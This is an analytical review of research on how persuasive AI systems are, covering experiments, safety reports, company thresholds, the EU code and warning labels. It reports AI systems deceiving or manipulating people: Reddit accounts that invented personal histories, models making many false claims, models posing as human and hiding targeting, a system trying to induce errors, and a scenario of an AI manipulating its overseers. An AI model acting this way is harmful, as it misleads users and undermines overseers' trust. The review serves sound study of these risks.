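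The claim had also appeared in other research. In January 2025, Carrella and colleagues cited the preprint as evidence that GPT-4's advantage "dropped significantly" without personal information, and used it to explain why targeted political messages are a growing concern. Salvi and colleagues have updated their article, but their correction doesn't change the papers and news stories that cite it.

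Readers have made the opposite mistake with the PNAS study, taking it as proof that personalization doesn't work. In their reply to Teeny and Matz, Hackenburg and Margetts say they had made clear that they expected future experiments to find an advantage, but in the passage they quote, they had only called such a result "plausible".

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks by an international group of experts, covers these experiments in a section on influence and manipulation. It concludes that in laboratory settings AI systems are often at least as persuasive as non-experts, and that evidence of their effect in the real world is limited.

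A table in that section lists seven experiments as a representative sample. It includes the PNAS study of model size and the UK conversation experiments, but omits the debate study and Hackenburg and Margetts' test of tailored messages. The table gives an effect of 12 points for the UK experiments, which is close to the 11.76 points of the most persuasive version of GPT-4o. The average in those experiments was 9.4 points, so a reader who takes 12 as typical would overestimate the effect of an ordinary model.

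The paper describes the evidence on personalization as mixed, with gains of about 3 percentage points in some studies and small or no gains in others. This summarizes the findings accurately, but the studies don't deserve equal weight. The best single estimate, from the UK experiments, is a gain of 0.43 points.

On model size, they report that a tenfold increase in computing power adds about 1.8 points. That matches the UK result for open models with identical chat training, but the gain among models that companies had trained further was much smaller and not statistically significant.

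The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose researchers helped run the UK experiments, lists post-training (training after a model's initial training) and instructions as the strongest influences on persuasion, ahead of model size and personalization. If size were the main factor, governments could concentrate on the few companies that can afford the largest models, but far more people can afford to train a small model to persuade.

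According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have also shifted their attention since the previous edition in January 2025, from misleading content sent to large audiences to flattery and emotional exploitation by chatbots. Tens of millions of people use AI companion apps. The report cites studies in which products optimized for engagement fostered dependence and reinforced harmful beliefs. It also considers a scenario in which an AI system manipulates the people overseeing it. The experiments in *Nature Human Behaviour* and PNAS provide very little evidence on either problem, since they tested only single messages and short conversations about public issues.

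### Company thresholds and the EU code

OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite decisions in 2025 about how to treat persuasion. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous capabilities the company tracks in its models, and it had included persuasion since 2023. In April 2025 OpenAI removed the category and said it would deal with the risk in other ways, such as its rules against using its products for political campaigning. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the debate study a month later, although the preprint had been available for a year.

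One of OpenAI's persuasion tests used arguments like those on r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit community where the Zurich researchers ran their secret experiment. Linch (2026) explains in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organization Forethought, that contractors rated arguments by AI models against arguments by people. GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile. The Zurich accounts, which posted on the forum itself, reached the 98th percentile.

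Linch sees the gap as a sign that laboratory tests underestimate what models can do. That may be right, but the two percentiles measure different things, since contractors rated the quality of an argument and Reddit users decided whether a comment had changed their minds. The Zurich accounts also invented personal histories, which can make an argument more persuasive without improving its quality.

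Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. King (2026) calls the threshold exploratory in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in direct conversation, in ways that could lead to severe harm. Because the threshold requires severe harm as well as influence, a nine-point shift on a policy question would not be enough to meet it.

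DeepMind's researchers have tried to measure manipulation by AI in nine studies with more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India, on topics such as investment decisions and the choice of dietary supplements. They measured participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to no AI, an AI instructed to manipulate them, or an AI steered without such instructions. Afterwards they measured attitudes again, along with choices in the simulated scenarios.

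The researchers also counted manipulative tactics in the transcripts, which separates how often a model tries to manipulate from how well it succeeds. An opinion scale can't do this. The models used the most manipulative tactics when the researchers told them to. They were least effective on health, and success on one topic didn't predict success on another, so a company can't assume that a test on politics applies to financial advice. King adds that behavior in these controlled studies doesn't necessarily predict behavior outside them.

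Shanghai AI Lab also included persuasion in the model tests it published in February 2026.

The European Union has taken a position similar to DeepMind's. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of the systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. The code's description of this risk covers persuasion, deception and personalized targeting. Companies can follow the voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

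Of these, personalized targeting has the weakest support from the experiments, at least when it relies on demographic facts. The code also has a gap in which models it covers, because the AI Act identifies advanced models mainly by the computing power used to train them. In the UK experiments, training for persuasion made a model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to fall well below the Act's threshold, about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

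### From changed opinions to manipulation

The table in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents its seven experiments as estimates of "model manipulation capabilities". In one of them, conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories among 2,190 people, which the table describes as arguably beneficial. Belief fell by 16.5 points, or about 20% according to Linch, and the effect was still present two months later. The result shows that a model can change strongly held beliefs, but calling it manipulation would require knowing how the model changed them.

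Whether the political experiments measured manipulation depends partly on the definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding. Hackenburg and Margetts' tailored messages come close to meeting that definition, since the researchers instructed GPT-4 to pass as a human and hide the targeting. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation by deception or the exploitation of biases, and they don't consider tailoring manipulative in itself. A 200-word message about NATO that made only true claims could therefore count as manipulation under the first definition and as ordinary argument under the second.

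Concealment matters less in the newer studies. Participants in the election experiments knew that an AI would try to persuade them, and the most effective instructions in the UK experiments were to use facts and evidence. This looks much more like rational persuasion, although many of the factual claims were wrong.

In the most persuasive UK conversations, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, and participants had little time to check them. Misleading people in this way can be manipulation even if the model doesn't intend to deceive them. But the opinion shift doesn't measure how much manipulation took place. False claims did not appear to persuade people more than accurate ones, so a model that made only accurate claims might have changed opinions just as much.

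An experiment can get closer to measuring manipulation by choosing an outcome that is clearly bad for the participant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes two examples. In one, 1,242 people answered trivia questions, whose correct answers let the researchers measure deception directly. AI systems moved their beliefs by 17 percentage points and human persuaders by 9. In the other, 108 people spent half an hour on realistic tasks with documents of 40,000 words while an AI tried to make them commit errors, and their error rate rose by 40 percentage points. That study had no human comparison, so it doesn't show whether a person trying to mislead them would have raised the error rate as much.

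### Do the results justify safeguards?

Salvi told Dolan that campaigns could use "armies of bots" to target undecided voters with messages that feel authentic, and that such influence would be hard to trace and regulate. He acknowledged that there was no evidence that AI had played a significant role in the 2024 elections.

Linch makes a more careful case for concern. Researchers can't ethically let a model lie, threaten or build a false friendship to test how persuasive it can be, but people who want to cause harm can use these methods. Linch therefore considers the Zurich experiment unethical but more realistic than most, especially because its accounts lied so easily. Linch also counts building relationships, capturing attention and creating new ideologies as persuasion, and no survey experiment has tested these.

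Even so, Linch rates current AI only somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion overall. That rating is lower than the experiments alone would suggest, because Linch gives more weight to how little influence AI seems to have had outside the laboratory. Linch also thinks the donation experiment overstates its result, because the canvassers were raising fractions of a pound.

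Simon argues that discussions of AI persuasion often confuse it with manipulation. In his terms, persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. He expects the difficulty of getting people's attention to limit both harmful and beneficial uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* offers some support for this view. Of the content that social media users see flagged as misleading, only about 1% is classified as AI-generated, and investigations by AI companies found little sign that people widely shared the output of influence operations.

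The disagreement is less about the experiments than about what to do before better evidence arrives. Waiting has drawbacks if models improve quickly, but so do safeguards. Limits on persuasion could make a chatbot worse at teaching, or at talking someone out of a conspiracy theory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that training models to be truthful can backfire if they learn to deceive in ways that are harder to detect.

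The experiments most strongly support checking models' accuracy. AISI found that the techniques that make models more persuasive also make them less accurate. Developers can test for this before release, and the case for doing so doesn't depend on how many votes a chatbot could change. The case for special rules on personalized messages is weaker if it rests on their persuasive power. Carrella and colleagues list other objections, which would hold even if tailoring made messages no more persuasive. People rarely consent to this use of their data, and a party can promise different things to different voters without its opponents ever seeing the messages.

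### Warnings and labels

Carrella and colleagues ran three studies to test one possible remedy, telling people that an ad is targeted. They used political ads that had run on Facebook in the UK and selected participants who scored in the top or bottom 30% for openness to experience. Each person rated five untargeted ads and ten that matched their personality, and five of the matching ads had a warning popup. In the later studies the popup described the ad as written "in a style tailored to appeal to you", and people had to click to close it.

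The table shows the differences in rated persuasiveness on a five-point scale.

| Study | Participants | Advantage of targeted ads | Change with the popup (95% confidence interval) | Share of the advantage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 0.215 | −0.026 (−0.097 to 0.044) | 12% |
| 2a | 432 | 0.149 | −0.033 (−0.106 to 0.039) | 22% |
| 2b | 669 | 0.171 | −0.063 (−0.126 to −0.001) | 37% |

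Only the last reduction was significant, and it was barely so. Carrella and colleagues then ran equivalence tests, which the PNAS comparison of generic and tailored messages lacked. They treated any change smaller than 0.126 points as negligible, and all three popup effects fell within that limit.

The limit is too large for this question. The advantage of targeting was only 0.15 to 0.22 points, so a popup warning could have removed more than half of it and still have counted as having no practical effect. The studies show that the warning didn't eliminate the advantage, but they don't rule out a useful reduction, particularly since all three estimates were reductions.

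Carrella and colleagues suggest that some people may have read the warning as a sign that the ad suited them. Participants also knew that the personality data came from a survey they had taken, which is less unsettling than learning that a website had inferred their personality from their browsing. The researchers asked participants to rate the ad but didn't measure whether a warning made people less likely to click on an ad or share it.

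Labels that identify a message as AI-written have a similar record. Hackenburg and Margetts hid GPT-4's role partly because earlier studies had found that people rate a message lower when they learn that an AI wrote it. A lower rating doesn't necessarily mean a smaller change of opinion. In the election experiments, people knew they were talking to an AI and still moved towards the candidate it supported. In the experiment with a biased writing assistant, warning people before or after the task didn't change its effect on their opinions.

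Labeling a message as AI-generated may even make it more persuasive. Stanford (2025) describes research by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which people were more open to opposing political views when told that the message came from an AI rather than a person. The debate study found a similar pattern among participants who believed their opponent was an AI, but only as a correlation.

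The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that labels identifying AI-generated content have not proven effective at reducing manipulation, and that people who know a lot about AI are as likely to be deceived as others. But there are reasons to require labels besides reducing opinion shifts. If manipulation means influence without full awareness, telling people who is addressing them, and why, makes the influence less manipulative, even if they agree just as often. Labels don't help in this way with false claims, which mislead people whether or not they know that an AI made them.
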